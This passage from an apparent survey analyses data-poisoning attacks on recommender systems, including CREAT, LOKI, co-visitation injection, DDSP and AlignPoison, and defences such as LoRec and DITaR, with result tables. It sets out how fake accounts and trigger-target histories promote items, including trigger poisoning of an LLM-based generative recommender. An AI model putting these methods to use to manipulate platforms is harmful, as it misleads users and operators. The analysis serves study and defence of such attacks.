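*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) makes the same assumption. Its attack, CREAT, replaces items with the target in 10% of the training histories, with at most two replacements per history on the MovieLens datasets and one on Beauty. The formal goal is to make the target appear in as many recommendation lists as possible after the model has trained on the changed data.

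CREAT uses reinforcement learning to choose which positions to replace. One reward favours positions where the target differs from the items before and after it, so that the model learns to connect the target with unrelated interests. Another favours variety among the surrounding items.

CREAT limits how far the history may change. It measures the change using optimal transport, which finds the least work needed to turn one collection of points into another, and compares the original and changed histories both as wholes and as short runs of consecutive items. The limit is the average distance for a group of candidate changes plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it varies with the group. CREAT penalizes changes that exceed it.

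The table shows the hit rate at ten for targets of medium popularity.

| Dataset | NARM, no attack | NARM, CREAT | BERT4Rec, no attack | BERT4Rec, CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1.7% | 14.3% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| MovieLens-20M | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.5% | 26.3% |

CREAT did better than the other attacks in the comparison, but its lead was sometimes smaller than the 20%-plus that Su and colleagues claim. For BERT4Rec on MovieLens-20M, a simple attack that added the target and popular items had a hit rate of 24.3%, and CREAT beat it by about 8%. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, CREAT raised the hit rate of rare targets from zero to 20%. Masked-item training therefore doesn't protect a model from this kind of attack.

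In a separate test with NARM on Beauty, removing the distance constraint raised the attack's hit rate from 56% to 63%. Both figures are far above the 15% in the main results, so the test may have used different targets.

Much of CREAT's effect might also occur in a static recommender. Changing 10% of the histories on Beauty adds the target to about 2,200 of them, while the average item has about 17 interactions. Matrix factorisation would also learn from those extra interactions, but the target's position in each history would matter only because it determines which item is replaced. Simpler attacks under the same limits did much worse, so the choice of position may matter, but it is unclear how often those attacks inserted the target.

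Su and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced CREAT's hit rate by about 27% for NARM and 26% for BERT4Rec. These percentages don't match the hit rates in the paper's main results for any of the three datasets, so they are only a rough guide.

### Does the position of an item matter?

None of these four studies of sequential recommenders tested a static model. We can still get some idea of the role of order by comparing their results with the shuffling experiments.

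On Steam, the 2021 attack raised the NDCG@10 of medium targets from 0.012 to 0.585 by adding two games, and the 2022 attack cut SASRec's accuracy by about a third by replacing one. Order probably explains little of this, because shuffling hardly affected SASRec's accuracy on Steam. Two games are a large part of a history that averages 13, so an order-blind model that reads the same history might be vulnerable too. However, carefully chosen games could exploit a response to order that doesn't show up in SASRec's accuracy on ordinary histories.

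MovieLens-1M gives better evidence for an effect of position. Replacing two items in a long history did enormous damage there, and shuffling also reduced accuracy sharply. In the 2021 experiment, the attack worked better on MovieLens-1M than on Beauty, even though the ten added items made up only about 6% of the average changed history, compared with 18% for the two added on Beauty. A plain average of past items would so have moved less on MovieLens-1M. The copies were also closer to the original models on MovieLens-1M, which may explain part of the difference.

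Recent items also matter to static models, but apparently less. Fan and colleagues found that removing the last 15 ratings from each user's MovieLens training history generally reduced accuracy more than removing the first 15, and the difference was greatest for models that use order. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) found a similar pattern for two sequential models on four datasets. Both studies changed the training data, so they give only indirect evidence about changing a history at run time.

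These position effects may be linked to next-item training. *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that early items in a history influence many more training predictions than late ones do. In the camping history, the tent is an input to all four predictions, but the gas canister is used only to predict the lantern. At run time, however, the latest items have the most influence. The paper's defence therefore adds larger disturbances to late items during training.

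Masked-item training doesn't have the same imbalance, because a late item can also help to predict earlier ones. If the imbalance makes models vulnerable, changing the end of a history should affect a model trained to predict the next item more than an otherwise identical one trained to predict masked items. The similar results for SASRec and BERT4Rec on MovieLens-1M give little support for this, but the two models differ in more than their training.

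## Injecting fake accounts into factorisation and next-item models

A data poisoning attack changes only the training data, so researchers could train a static recommender and a sequential one on data containing the same fake accounts and compare the results. The closest published experiment tested LOKI, an attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. They tried it on matrix factorisation trained with BPR, which ignores order, and on FPMC, which adds transitions from the user's latest item.

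### How LOKI builds a false history

LOKI's attacker can't look inside the shop's recommender or make the shop retrain it. Instead, the attacker trains several recommenders on the users' histories and treats them as a simulator of the real one. The simulator combines their rankings by a weighted vote. With M models, item i gets

score(i) = −(1/M) Σ_m w_m · rank_m(i)

where rank_m(i) is the item's place in model m's list and w_m is that model's weight. With two models of weight 1, a lantern ranked 2nd and 6th scores −4 and beats a stove ranked 1st and 9th, which scores −5.

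The attacker also needs to know how a false history would change these models. LOKI estimates this with an influence function, as INFAttack did later. If a false training sample z gets a small extra weight ε, the target's score f for a chosen user changes at the rate

df/dε ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

where θ is the model's parameters, L is the training loss and H is the loss's curvature. Adding one sample to a dataset of N samples corresponds to an ε of about 1/N. Suppose a model has a single parameter, f has a slope of 2, the curvature is 4, and the loss on the false sample has a slope of −0.8. The rate is then −2 × (−0.8) / 4 = 0.4. In a dataset of 100,000 samples, one false sample would raise the target's score by about 0.000004, so the attacker needs many of them.

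LOKI builds each history with a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. At each step, the agent reads the history so far and picks a group of items, and LOKI samples an item from that group. One group contains all the targets, another contains everything the target users have already chosen, and the rest are clusters of similar items. The reward is the estimated rise in the targets' scores for the target users, averaged over the simulator's models.

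Choosing groups instead of items speeds up the agent's learning but makes the planted transitions less exact. For example, the agent can learn to put a target after camping cookware, but not after one particular stove. Zhang and colleagues argue that a poisoning attack doesn't need exact patterns. If so, much of LOKI's effect could come from associations between kinds of items, which matrix factorisation can learn too.

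### LOKI's results on the two models

The experiment used a version of Amazon Beauty with 22,363 users and 12,101 items. About 670 fake accounts, equal to 3% of the users, performed 15 actions each, compared with an average of 6.5 for real users. Together they added about 10,000 interactions to the 146,031 real ones. This is a large addition, and the estimate assumes that changes to the data are small.

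Zhang and colleagues chose 20 target items and 20 target users. They measured the display rate, the share of target users who had a target item in their top ten recommendations. For comparison, they ran two simple attacks, one that mixed the target items with random items and one that paired them with popular items.

LOKI beat both simple attacks on both models, and its display rate was on average more than eight times that of the better simple attack. Its advantage was larger on FPMC than on matrix factorisation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FPMC's ability to learn more complicated patterns, which gives an attacker more to manipulate.

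The paper gives the display rate as a number only for FPMC, where it was 0.055, and shows the other rates in charts. With 20 users and 20 targets there are 400 user-target pairs, so if the rate is an average over the targets, 0.055 means the attack succeeded for 22 of them. A few easily influenced users could account for many of those 22.

A larger advantage over simple attacks doesn't make FPMC more vulnerable than matrix factorisation. Suppose the better simple attack got a target shown to 10% of users under matrix factorisation and 1% under FPMC, and LOKI raised these figures to 15% and 8%. LOKI's advantage would be larger on FPMC (seven percentage points against five), but matrix factorisation would still show the target to almost twice as many users.

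The result suggests that careful planning helps the attacker more against FPMC. But it doesn't isolate the effect of transitions, because LOKI's histories may also contain more target items than the simple ones. The random attack never repeated an item within a history, and Zhang and colleagues mention no such limit for LOKI.

It is also unclear whether the two models received the same fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues call their set-up "leave-one-out", which suggests that the simulator excluded the model under attack, but they also say that it combined all the methods. If the simulator did exclude that model, they used a different simulator to plan each attack.

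Shuffling the items within each finished LOKI history before training FPMC would be a better test. FPMC's matrix-factorisation part would still receive the same items, so a large fall in the display rate would suggest that the attack depends on the transitions between items.

The journal version, *LOKI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), extended the tests to four recommenders and several datasets, and again found the LOKI attack stronger than existing attacks. It too compares attacks with each other, not static recommenders with sequential ones.

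Neither of the two models in the 2020 experiment is a deep network. Yue and colleagues considered LOKI infeasible against recurrent networks and Transformers because the curvature calculation would take too much computation, but Du and colleagues later used an influence function against SASRec and BERT4Rec.

### Poisoning recommenders that don't predict the next item

Many shops and video sites list related items on each item's page. A simple way to choose them is to count how many people visited both items. Co-visitation injection, an attack from 2017, adds false visits to both items in a pair. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an attack on recommenders that use association rules. *A Survey of Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures in Recommender Systems* links it to YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

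A few fake visits can be enough to promote an obscure item if the site adjusts for popularity. Suppose a tent's page ranks related items by the number of visitors they share with the tent, divided by their own total visitors. A headlamp that shares 40 of its 2,000 visitors with the tent scores 0.02. An obscure target with 20 real visitors, none of whom looked at the tent, scores zero. If five fake accounts visit both the tent and the target, the target's score rises to 5/25, or 0.2, ten times the headlamp's.

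This calculation involves no next-item objective, and the fake accounts can visit the two items in either order. The attack can still get a target shown to people who are looking at one particular item, much as a planted transition could in a sequential recommender. Order would matter if a site counted visits in only one direction, but the method would then be a simple Markov chain, which still wouldn't need autoregressive training.

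In the LOKI experiment, the simple attack that paired target items with popular ones, a variant of co-visitation injection, did poorly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the popular items didn't match the target users' tastes. This mismatch matters less on an item page, where every visitor can see the same list. So the poor result is weak evidence of how well co-visitation injection works on the systems it was designed for.

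Attackers can also copy a static recommender before poisoning it. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) trained a surrogate model to estimate how closely a collaborative-filtering system relates its items, then planned attacks on the surrogate and transferred them to the original. The paper reports that this worked on various collaborative-filtering algorithms. In the same year, Yue and colleagues used the same two stages, extraction followed by poisoning, against sequential recommenders.

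*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents another attack based on reinforcement learning and tests it on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets. Testing that many algorithms helps show that an attack is general, but an adaptive attack can learn a different strategy for each one. If it did better on a recurrent network than on a static model, the network might be more vulnerable, or the attack might have found a better strategy for it. Researchers could separate these explanations by training each recommender on the fake histories designed for the other.

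### Alternating a target with unlikely items

Yue and colleagues' 2021 poisoning attack built on co-visitation injection and PoisonRec. Their false histories alternate target items with items that the copied model scores as unlikely to appear alongside them. They promoted 25 targets at once, picking one at random at each step. They added fake accounts equal to about 1% of the real users: 60 on MovieLens-1M, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Amazon Beauty.

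They then retrained each recommender once. The table shows the targets' NDCG@10 before and after the attack, for the same popularity groups as in the profile pollution experiment.

| Dataset | Target | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Popular | 0.202 → 0.205 | 0.217 → 0.351 | 0.201 → 0.213 |
| MovieLens-1M | Medium | 0.037 → 0.053 | 0.034 → 0.067 | 0.036 → 0.048 |
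| MovieLens-1M | Rare | 0.005 → 0.016 | 0.008 → 0.032 | 0.009 → 0.017 |
| Steam | Popular | 0.313 → 0.347 | 0.327 → 0.352 | 0.311 → 0.324 |
| Steam | Medium | 0.012 → 0.026 | 0.012 → 0.021 | 0.009 → 0.014 |
| Steam | Rare | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.004 |
| Amazon Beauty | Popular | 0.261 → 0.425 | 0.246 → 0.477 | 0.260 → 0.364 |
| Amazon Beauty | Medium | 0.023 → 0.217 | 0.030 → 0.309 | 0.027 → 0.135 |
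| Amazon Beauty | Rare | 0.002 → 0.086 | 0.009 → 0.235 | 0.002 → 0.036 |

On Beauty, the average across the three models rose from 0.066 to 0.240. The attack had much less effect on the other two datasets. It was weaker than profile pollution on all three, which Yue and colleagues attribute partly to promoting several targets at once and partly to profile pollution's ability to adapt to each user's history.

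BERT4Rec was the least affected model on every dataset. Averaged over the datasets, with popularity groups weighted by size, the targets' NDCG@10 rose by 0.107 for SASRec, 0.065 for NARM and 0.037 for BERT4Rec. These results fit the claim about autoregressive training better than the extraction results did, since BERT4Rec is the only one of the three that isn't autoregressive.

The difference is more likely due to training direction than to label repetition. BERT4Rec also learns from later items, and what it learns from them may not carry over fully to run time. Label repetition is about the same in both kinds of training, because about half the items in an alternating history are targets, so they make up about half the labels whether a model predicts the next item or fills in hidden ones.

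The quality of the copies probably isn't the reason either, because planning the attack on the original models gave similar results. But the three models differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison can't show whether the objective is responsible.

These scores again come from ranking each target against only 100 random items. A target that ranked about 4,300th of Beauty's 54,542 items for every user would score 0.24, so the average after the attack could include many users who would never see the target in a list of ten.

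The large effect on Beauty may also be due more to scarce data than to order. With 402 accounts and histories of 50 items, each target would appear about 400 times in the fake data, while an average item has about seven real interactions. On MovieLens-1M, each target would appear about 240 times, while an average item has about 290 real interactions. Steam doesn't fit this explanation, because each target would appear about ten times as often as the average real item, yet the attack still had little effect.

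Even without the repeats, each Beauty target would gain about 260 cells in the binary matrix used for matrix factorisation. That might be enough to promote the target strongly, but Yue and colleagues did not train a static model on the poisoned data.

### Promoting a target alongside preferred items

DDSP, a 2025 attack by Zhao and colleagues, takes almost the opposite approach to repetition. It never repeats an item within a fake history, so the target can appear at most once in each.

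The attack has two parts. One is a new loss for training the surrogate model. Earlier attacks typically trained the surrogate to rank the target above everything in a user's recommendation list, which pushed the user's preferred items down. Zhao and colleagues instead used

L_attack = Σ_u Σ_{i in list of u} (score(u, i) − score(u, t))²

where t is the target. This brings the target's score close to those of the items the user already likes. They also added a contrastive term, which moves the target's vector towards those items and away from the rest of the catalogue.

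The squared loss pulls the scores of the target and the preferred items toward each other. Zhao and colleagues describe this as promoting them together, which isn't quite right because the higher score falls. If a preferred item, such as a stove, scores 3.0 and the target scores 1.0, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed user vector of length 1 lowers the stove's score to 2.6 and raises the target's to 1.4. The squared loss stops changing the scores once they are equal, and the ordinary recommendation loss, which trains the surrogate at the same time, can raise the stove's score again. The squared loss doesn't use item order, so an attacker could also use it with a matrix-factorisation surrogate.

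The other part generates the false histories. Like the extraction attack, it feeds the surrogate's recommendations back as inputs, but it favours items that differ from those already in the history because Zhao and colleagues wanted the target to appear with a wide range of items.

They tested the attack on SASRec and on CL4SRec, a sequential recommender that adds contrastive learning. The fake accounts amounted to 1% of users, had histories of average length, and promoted one unpopular item. The surrogate was a SASRec trained on 10% of the real interactions. The table shows hit rates at ten for the stronger of two versions of the attack.

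| Victim | Dataset | Target item | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, DDSP | Accuracy, random fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Amazon Beauty | 0.01% → 4.29% | 7.70% | 7.32% | 7.30% |
| SASRec | Amazon Sports | 0.03% → 5.94% | 3.68% | 3.55% | 3.50% |
| SASRec | Amazon Toys | 0.02% → 4.66% | 8.33% | 8.17% | 8.01% |
| CL4SRec | Amazon Beauty | 0.00% → 3.17% | 7.56% | 7.33% | 7.27% |
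| CL4SRec | Amazon Sports | 0.06% → 4.07% | 3.69% | 3.64% | 3.48% |
| CL4SRec | Amazon Toys | 0.05% → 4.32% | 8.27% | 8.00% | 7.98% |

The accuracy figures are too low to come from a test with 100 sampled items, where random ranking would score about 10%. They were probably computed by ranking the full catalogue, so these hit rates are easier to interpret than the 2021 scores. On Beauty, about 220 fake accounts put the target item in the top-ten recommendations of about 960 real users.

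The attack reduced accuracy by 1.4% to 4.9% of its original level. Fake accounts that mixed the target with random items reduced accuracy slightly more in all six settings, but got the target shown to at most 0.07% of users. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore come from adding any false data rather than from promoting the target, although the differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

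Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, found something similar with untargeted fake accounts. He added fake users to the training data of SASRec and GRU4Rec, up to 20% of the number of real users. The fake users interacted with random, popular or unpopular items, or, on the MovieLens datasets, items from one genre. Accuracy changed fairly little, but the recommendations changed a lot. On a dataset of check-ins in Tokyo, SASRec's recommendation lists with and without the fake users had almost nothing in common.

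Recommendations can therefore change substantially without a large change in accuracy. However, some of the observed change might have occurred without fake users, because retraining a network from a different random start can also alter its lists. Betello compared the poisoned models only with the original one and did not test a static model.

Zhao and colleagues say that two of the other attacks they compare, GTA and CLeaR, have limited success because they don't fully account for the order of items. A third, from *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (2023), was designed for sequential models. Against SASRec, CLeaR beat this sequential attack on Beauty, with a hit rate of 3.5% against 2.5%, and narrowly on Sports, but did worse on Toys. The sequential attack also did better in all three tests on CL4SRec. Designing an attack for sequences therefore seems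 to help in some settings but not all.

Zhao and colleagues attribute much of DDSP's success to co-occurrence. In the simpler version of the attack, removing the preference for varied items cut the target's hit rate against SASRec from 4.0% to 3.3% on Beauty and from 5.5% to 4.6% on Sports, but made almost no difference on Toys. Static models also learn from co-occurrence, so variety might help an attack on matrix factorisation too.

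The paper that introduced the 2023 attack explains the vulnerability differently, arguing that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from patterns within its own data as well as from next items, gives attackers new opportunities. Zhao and colleagues' comparison doesn't clearly support this. The 2023 attack did slightly better against CL4SRec than against SASRec on Beauty and Sports, and slightly worse on Toys, while DDSP did worse against CL4SRec on all three datasets. DDSP had an advantage against SASRec, though, because its surrogate had the same design.

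DDSP and LOKI were tested on the same number of users and items from Beauty. DDSP reached 4.3% of all real users with about 2,000 false interactions, while LOKI had a display rate of 5.5% among 20 chosen users with about 10,000. These results don't show whether SASRec is easier to poison than FPMC, because DDSP is a newer attack, promoted one target instead of 20, and was aimed at everyone.

### Giving suspicious accounts less weight

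If learning from item order creates a special weakness, defences designed for static recommenders might fail on sequential ones. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes poisoning as a way to manipulate the transitions a sequential model learns. Its defence estimates how likely each account is to be fake and gives suspicious accounts less weight in training.

In the earlier counting example, ten fake accounts gave the target a probability of 9.1% after item A. If each counted for a fifth of a real account, the probability would fall to 2/102, or about 2%. An operator could weight accounts the same way in matrix factorisation.

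LoRec uses the order of items in a history to estimate the weights. For each item, it combines the item's vector with the recommender's prediction of the next item. A small attention network summarises these pairs and outputs the probability that the account is fake. LoRec trains this network on known fake accounts and on the shop's existing users, whom it labels as real even though some may be fake.

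A detector trained only on known fakes may miss new kinds of fakes. LoRec therefore also prompts a language model to estimate, from a description of each user's history, how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec trains its own summary to resemble the language model's internal representation of the answer.

Order can therefore help the defender as well as the attacker. A history that jumps between camping gear and cookery books might look normal as a set but unusual as a sequence. This advantage may shrink when an attacker builds histories from a recommender's predictions, because such a model would then rate each new item as likely to come next. Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that one earlier detector relies on fake users behaving unpredictably, and that attacks of this kind violate that assumption.

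They also found that adversarial training gave limited protection against two attacks that promote items. One of these, the bandwagon attack, pairs a target with popular items and doesn't need to plant any particular transition from one item to the next. They report that LoRec made several sequential models more robust, but didn't compare its benefit with that of a similar defence for a static recommender.

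### Correcting false orders inside real histories

An operator who discovers false data after training also has to remove its effects. In *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) study false interactions within real users' histories. They argue that most existing correction methods were made for collaborative filtering and do not handle the dependence between items over time well.

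DITaR looks for interactions where purchasing patterns and item descriptions don't match. It then uses an influence function to estimate which of these make the model less accurate. Finally, it adjusts the trained model to undo their effect, with a smaller adjustment on clean data to preserve what the model has learned from real interactions.

DITaR was compared with three methods that divide the training data into ten parts and train a separate model on each, so that when the operator finds false data, only the affected models need retraining. The table shows NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M for SISA, the oldest of these methods, and for full retraining after the false interactions are removed.

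| Model | Original clean data | Full retraining | SISA | DITaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.109 | 0.247 |
| GRU4Rec | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.082 | 0.245 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.279 | 0.267 | 0.241 | 0.276 |

Qin and colleagues tested only sequential models, so their results show that the older methods work poorly on those models, but not that order is the reason. SISA did badly with SASRec and GRU4Rec, which seems to support the claim about order, but it reduced BERT4Rec's accuracy by only about 14%, even though BERT4Rec uses order too. Each of SISA's models also learns from only a tenth of the data, which could hurt a static recommender as well.

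In another experiment, which bears more directly on order, Qin and colleagues compared three kinds of false interaction on MovieLens-1M: repeating an item, replacing an item with an unrelated one, and swapping two non-adjacent items. Unrelated replacements consistently reduced accuracy, while repetition had mixed effects. Swaps improved accuracy, which they attribute to the model relying less on rigid patterns.

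The swaps changed only the order, so some false transitions evidently don't hurt accuracy. But random swaps create different transitions in different histories, so they don't show what happens when many fake accounts all plant the same one.

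## Tying a target to a trigger item in a generative recommender

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies fake accounts that all plant the same transition, from a popular trigger item to an obscure target item. The attack aims to promote the target to users whose latest item is the trigger, whereas most of the attacks in the previous section aimed to promote a target to as many users as possible. It attacks a generative recommender, which writes out the next item's identifier one piece at a time.

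### Items as short strings of tokens

SASRec gives each item its own vector and scores every item in the catalogue. Many generative recommenders instead give each item a semantic ID, a short string of tokens based on the item's content. TIGER (2023) is the usual example. According to *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026), TIGER computes a vector from an item's content, quantises that vector into a few codes, and learns to generate the codes of the next item.

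Quantising a vector means replacing it with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. TIGER does this in stages, with each stage encoding the remainder from the one before. Suppose the first codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second contains (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). A stove at (0.8, 0.3) is closest to the first entry of the first codebook. Subtracting that entry leaves (−0.2, 0.3), which is closest to the first entry of the second codebook, so the stove's ID is 1-1. Boots at (1.1, −0.1) get 1-2, and a cookery book at (0.1, 0.9) gets 2-2. The stove and the boots share a first token because their vectors are similar.

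In *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a version of TIGER with three codebooks of 256 entries each, enough for about 16.8 million three-token strings. Similar items can still get the same three tokens, so a fourth token tells them apart. In *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the finished IDs form a lookup table that doesn't change while the recommender trains.

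The recommender reads the IDs in a user's history H and writes the ID of the next item from left to right. If item i has the tokens z₁, …, z_L, its probability is

p(i | H) = Π_{ℓ=1}^{L} p(z_ℓ | H, z₁, …, z_{ℓ−1})

Training raises this probability for the item that actually came next, the standard objective described in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026).

The model produces its list of recommendations with beam search, which keeps only the most likely partial IDs after each token. Suppose each ID has two tokens and the search keeps two candidates at each step. After a user chooses a tent and a stove, the first token has a probability of 0.5 for cooking gear, 0.3 for lighting and 0.2 for footwear, so the search drops footwear. If boots have 90% of the footwear probability, their overall probability is 0.18, yet they can't be recommended, while a lantern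 with half of the lighting probability can be, at only 0.15.

Beam search often drops plausible items before their semantic IDs are complete. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Li, 2026) found that by the last semantic token, TIGER had kept only 29.9% of the held-out next items that were plausible recommendations beforehand. An attacker's target can be lost in the same way, since it can't reach the recommendation list if the beam drops its first token.

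### Autoregression over items and over tokens

SASRec is autoregressive over items because it learns to predict each item in a history from the items before it. A generative recommender that produces each item's tokens from left to right is also autoregressive over those tokens. The 2021 claim by Yue and colleagues was about autoregression over items, and none of the models they attacked used semantic IDs.

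A model could generate tokens in this way without using the order of items in a user's history. For example, it could take an unordered basket of camping gear and generate the ID of a missing item token by token. Models can also use semantic IDs without generating them. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) describes ranking models at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that use them as input features.

Splitting an item into tokens doesn't alone change which associations a model can learn. In the earlier A-to-T example, if T shared its first token with C, a model that matched the counts would give that token a probability of 50/110 and T a probability of 10/50 given that token, which still multiply to 9.1%. But in practice, beam search can drop T before reaching its last token, and training on one item also affects predictions for others with the same first tokens.

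### The same attack with and without the trigger

In the main experiments, Zhang, Duan and colleagues built their recommender on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained it first to predict the next item and then with reinforcement learning. The results don't separate the effects of the two stages, so they can't be attributed to next-item training alone.

The experiments used two sets of Amazon reviews, one of industrial and scientific products (Industrial) and one of office products (Office), and MicroLens, a dataset of short videos. Each target came from the least popular 20% of items and had its own trigger from the 20 most popular items. Fake histories made up 0.5% or 1% of the training histories. The attacker could query the recommender with any history and see the full catalogue, but could not edit item descriptions or IDs.

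To measure success, they took real test histories that contained the trigger and cut them off there, so that the trigger was always the last item. They then compared how often the target appeared in the recommendations before and after poisoning:

lift@K = (100/N) · Σ_j [hit_poisoned(j) − hit_clean(j)]

N is the number of test histories, and each hit is 1 if the target is in the top K and 0 otherwise. If the target were in the top K for 4 of 200 histories before the attack and 64 after it, the lift would be 30 percentage points.

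In one test case, a customer had looked at cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper. The caliper was the trigger, and the target was a metal hose clamp. The clean model didn't include the clamp in its top 50, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

The most informative comparison is between fake histories where the target directly follows random items and ones where the trigger comes between the random items and the target. The table shows the lift in the top ten, in percentage points.

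| Dataset | Fake histories | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Industrial | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Office | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Office | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 |

The target is the last item equally often in both versions, so the number of times it appears can't explain the difference. The recommender learned to connect the target with a context that included the trigger. The attack probably didn't just make the target popular everywhere, because the histories without the trigger should then have promoted it too.

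The promotion may still reach people who haven't seen the trigger, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't rule this out. They describe a second set of test histories without the trigger but don't report target exposure for it. Accuracy on histories not ending in a trigger stayed about the same on the Amazon datasets and fell slightly on MicroLens, but this doesn't show that the target was absent, because a user could be recommended both the correct item and the target. Spillover seems most likely for people whose last item resembles the trigger. In the test case above, the angle gauge and the caliper share a first token, so a false link from the caliper might also affect people who had just looked at the gauge.

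Some of the smaller differences may be noise. On MicroLens, the lift fell from 11.3 to 9.8 when the number of fake histories doubled. For two other versions of the attack on Industrial, all 20 reported lifts are multiples of 1/75, which suggests a test set of about 75 histories. One history would then change the lift by 1.3 points. The lift of 0.1 without the trigger is too small for a single test on 75 histories, so it may be an average over several runs or come from a different set, but neither would explain a gap of 43 points.

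The comparison doesn't show whether order matters, because placing the trigger just before the target both creates a transition between them and puts them in the same history. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test fake histories with the trigger after the target or several places before it.

### Choosing the items before the trigger

The full AlignPoison method replaces the random items before the trigger with one or two selected items. It favours items that the recommender often suggests and that already lead it to suggest the trigger. This makes the fake histories look more like the real histories in which people reach the trigger. The table compares the method's top-ten lift with that of the best alternative. In every case, the trigger comes just before the target.

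| Dataset | Fake histories | Best alternative | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Industrial | 1% | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing the context roughly doubled the lift on MicroLens and added 14 points on Industrial at the lower ratio. Those 14 points are about ten histories if the test set has 75. On Office at 1%, choosing the context added almost nothing to the top-ten lift, and random items did slightly better than chosen ones in the top three and top five.

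On Office at 0.5%, choosing context items only for their popularity gave a top-three lift of 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 from random items. Choosing them only because they led to the trigger gave 11.2, and combining the two criteria gave 16.6.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues call the link between the chosen items and the trigger "decoding alignment", which suggests that it depends on generating tokens. But they measure it by the trigger's rank in an ordinary recommendation list. SASRec and item-similarity models also return such lists, so an attacker could choose the context in the same way. The reason for choosing it isn't specific to tokens either. The probability that a real history ends with context Q and then the trigger is

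P(Q) × P(trigger | Q)

so a context helps more if it is common and often leads to the trigger. This holds for any recommender that uses the last few items.

### Would a simpler recommender learn the same link?

AlignPoison was tested only on generative recommenders, not on SASRec, matrix factorisation or a recommender that counts which items people visit together. Replacing Qwen with Llama-3.2-1B in one experiment gave a similar result, with a top-ten lift of 18.7 points on MicroLens at 0.5%.

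A rough calculation suggests that a simple Markov chain could be even easier to attack. MicroLens has 37,842 training interactions. If each counts as one history, a ratio of 1% allows about 380 fake histories, or 19 for each of 20 trigger-target pairs. Each trigger appears about 300 to 500 times in the real data. Even if a trigger had 500 real transitions, at most 26 other items could follow it 19 or more times. The target would therefore rank 27th or higher and appear in every top-50 list after the trigger.

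In the generative recommender, the top-50 lift at this ratio was only 11.5 points with random context and 24.1 with AlignPoison. But the comparison depends on how the attacker's budget is counted. The paper also describes the ratio as a limit on false interactions. With four items in each history, that limit would allow about five histories per pair, too few to guarantee a place in the top 50.

The co-visitation attack from the previous section also ties a target to a particular item, and it needs neither next-item training nor semantic IDs. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) reports trials of the attack on real services. On average, each of the 20 videos promoted on YouTube over three weeks appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos.

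Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also provide evidence from static models that make personal recommendations. In *IndirectAD*, they attacked weighted matrix factorisation and two autoencoders by placing the target in fake histories with an item that was easier to promote. They call this second item a trigger, but it connects the target to users' existing tastes and doesn't have to be the last item in a history.

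With ten fake accounts on Amazon Books, the share of users who saw the target in their top 20 rose from zero to 1.14% for matrix factorisation and 0.76% for each autoencoder. With a comparison attack, the share reached at most 0.10%. These increases are far smaller than AlignPoison's, but Mao and colleagues measured exposure across all the users they wanted to reach, whereas AlignPoison's tests included only histories that ended with the trigger.

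### Seen and reversed transitions in SASRec and TIGER

Ding and colleagues provide the closest comparison of a generative recommender with an ordinary sequential one, although they didn't test an attack. They divided real test cases by whether the transition from the user's last item to the next one had appeared in training. In some of the cases where it hadn't, the reverse transition had. The table shows each model's NDCG@10 for the item the user chose.

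| Dataset | SASRec, transition seen | TIGER, transition seen | SASRec, only reverse seen | TIGER, only reverse seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.077 | 0.116 |
| Amazon Sports | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Yelp | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Amazon Office | 0.241 | 0.272 | 0.073 | 0.091 |

Poisoning adds the transition from the trigger to the target to the model's training data. SASRec predicted transitions seen in training much better than TIGER on Beauty, Sports and Yelp, while TIGER did better on Office and the two were close on the other three datasets. SASRec might therefore learn a planted transition at least as well as a generative recommender on many datasets.

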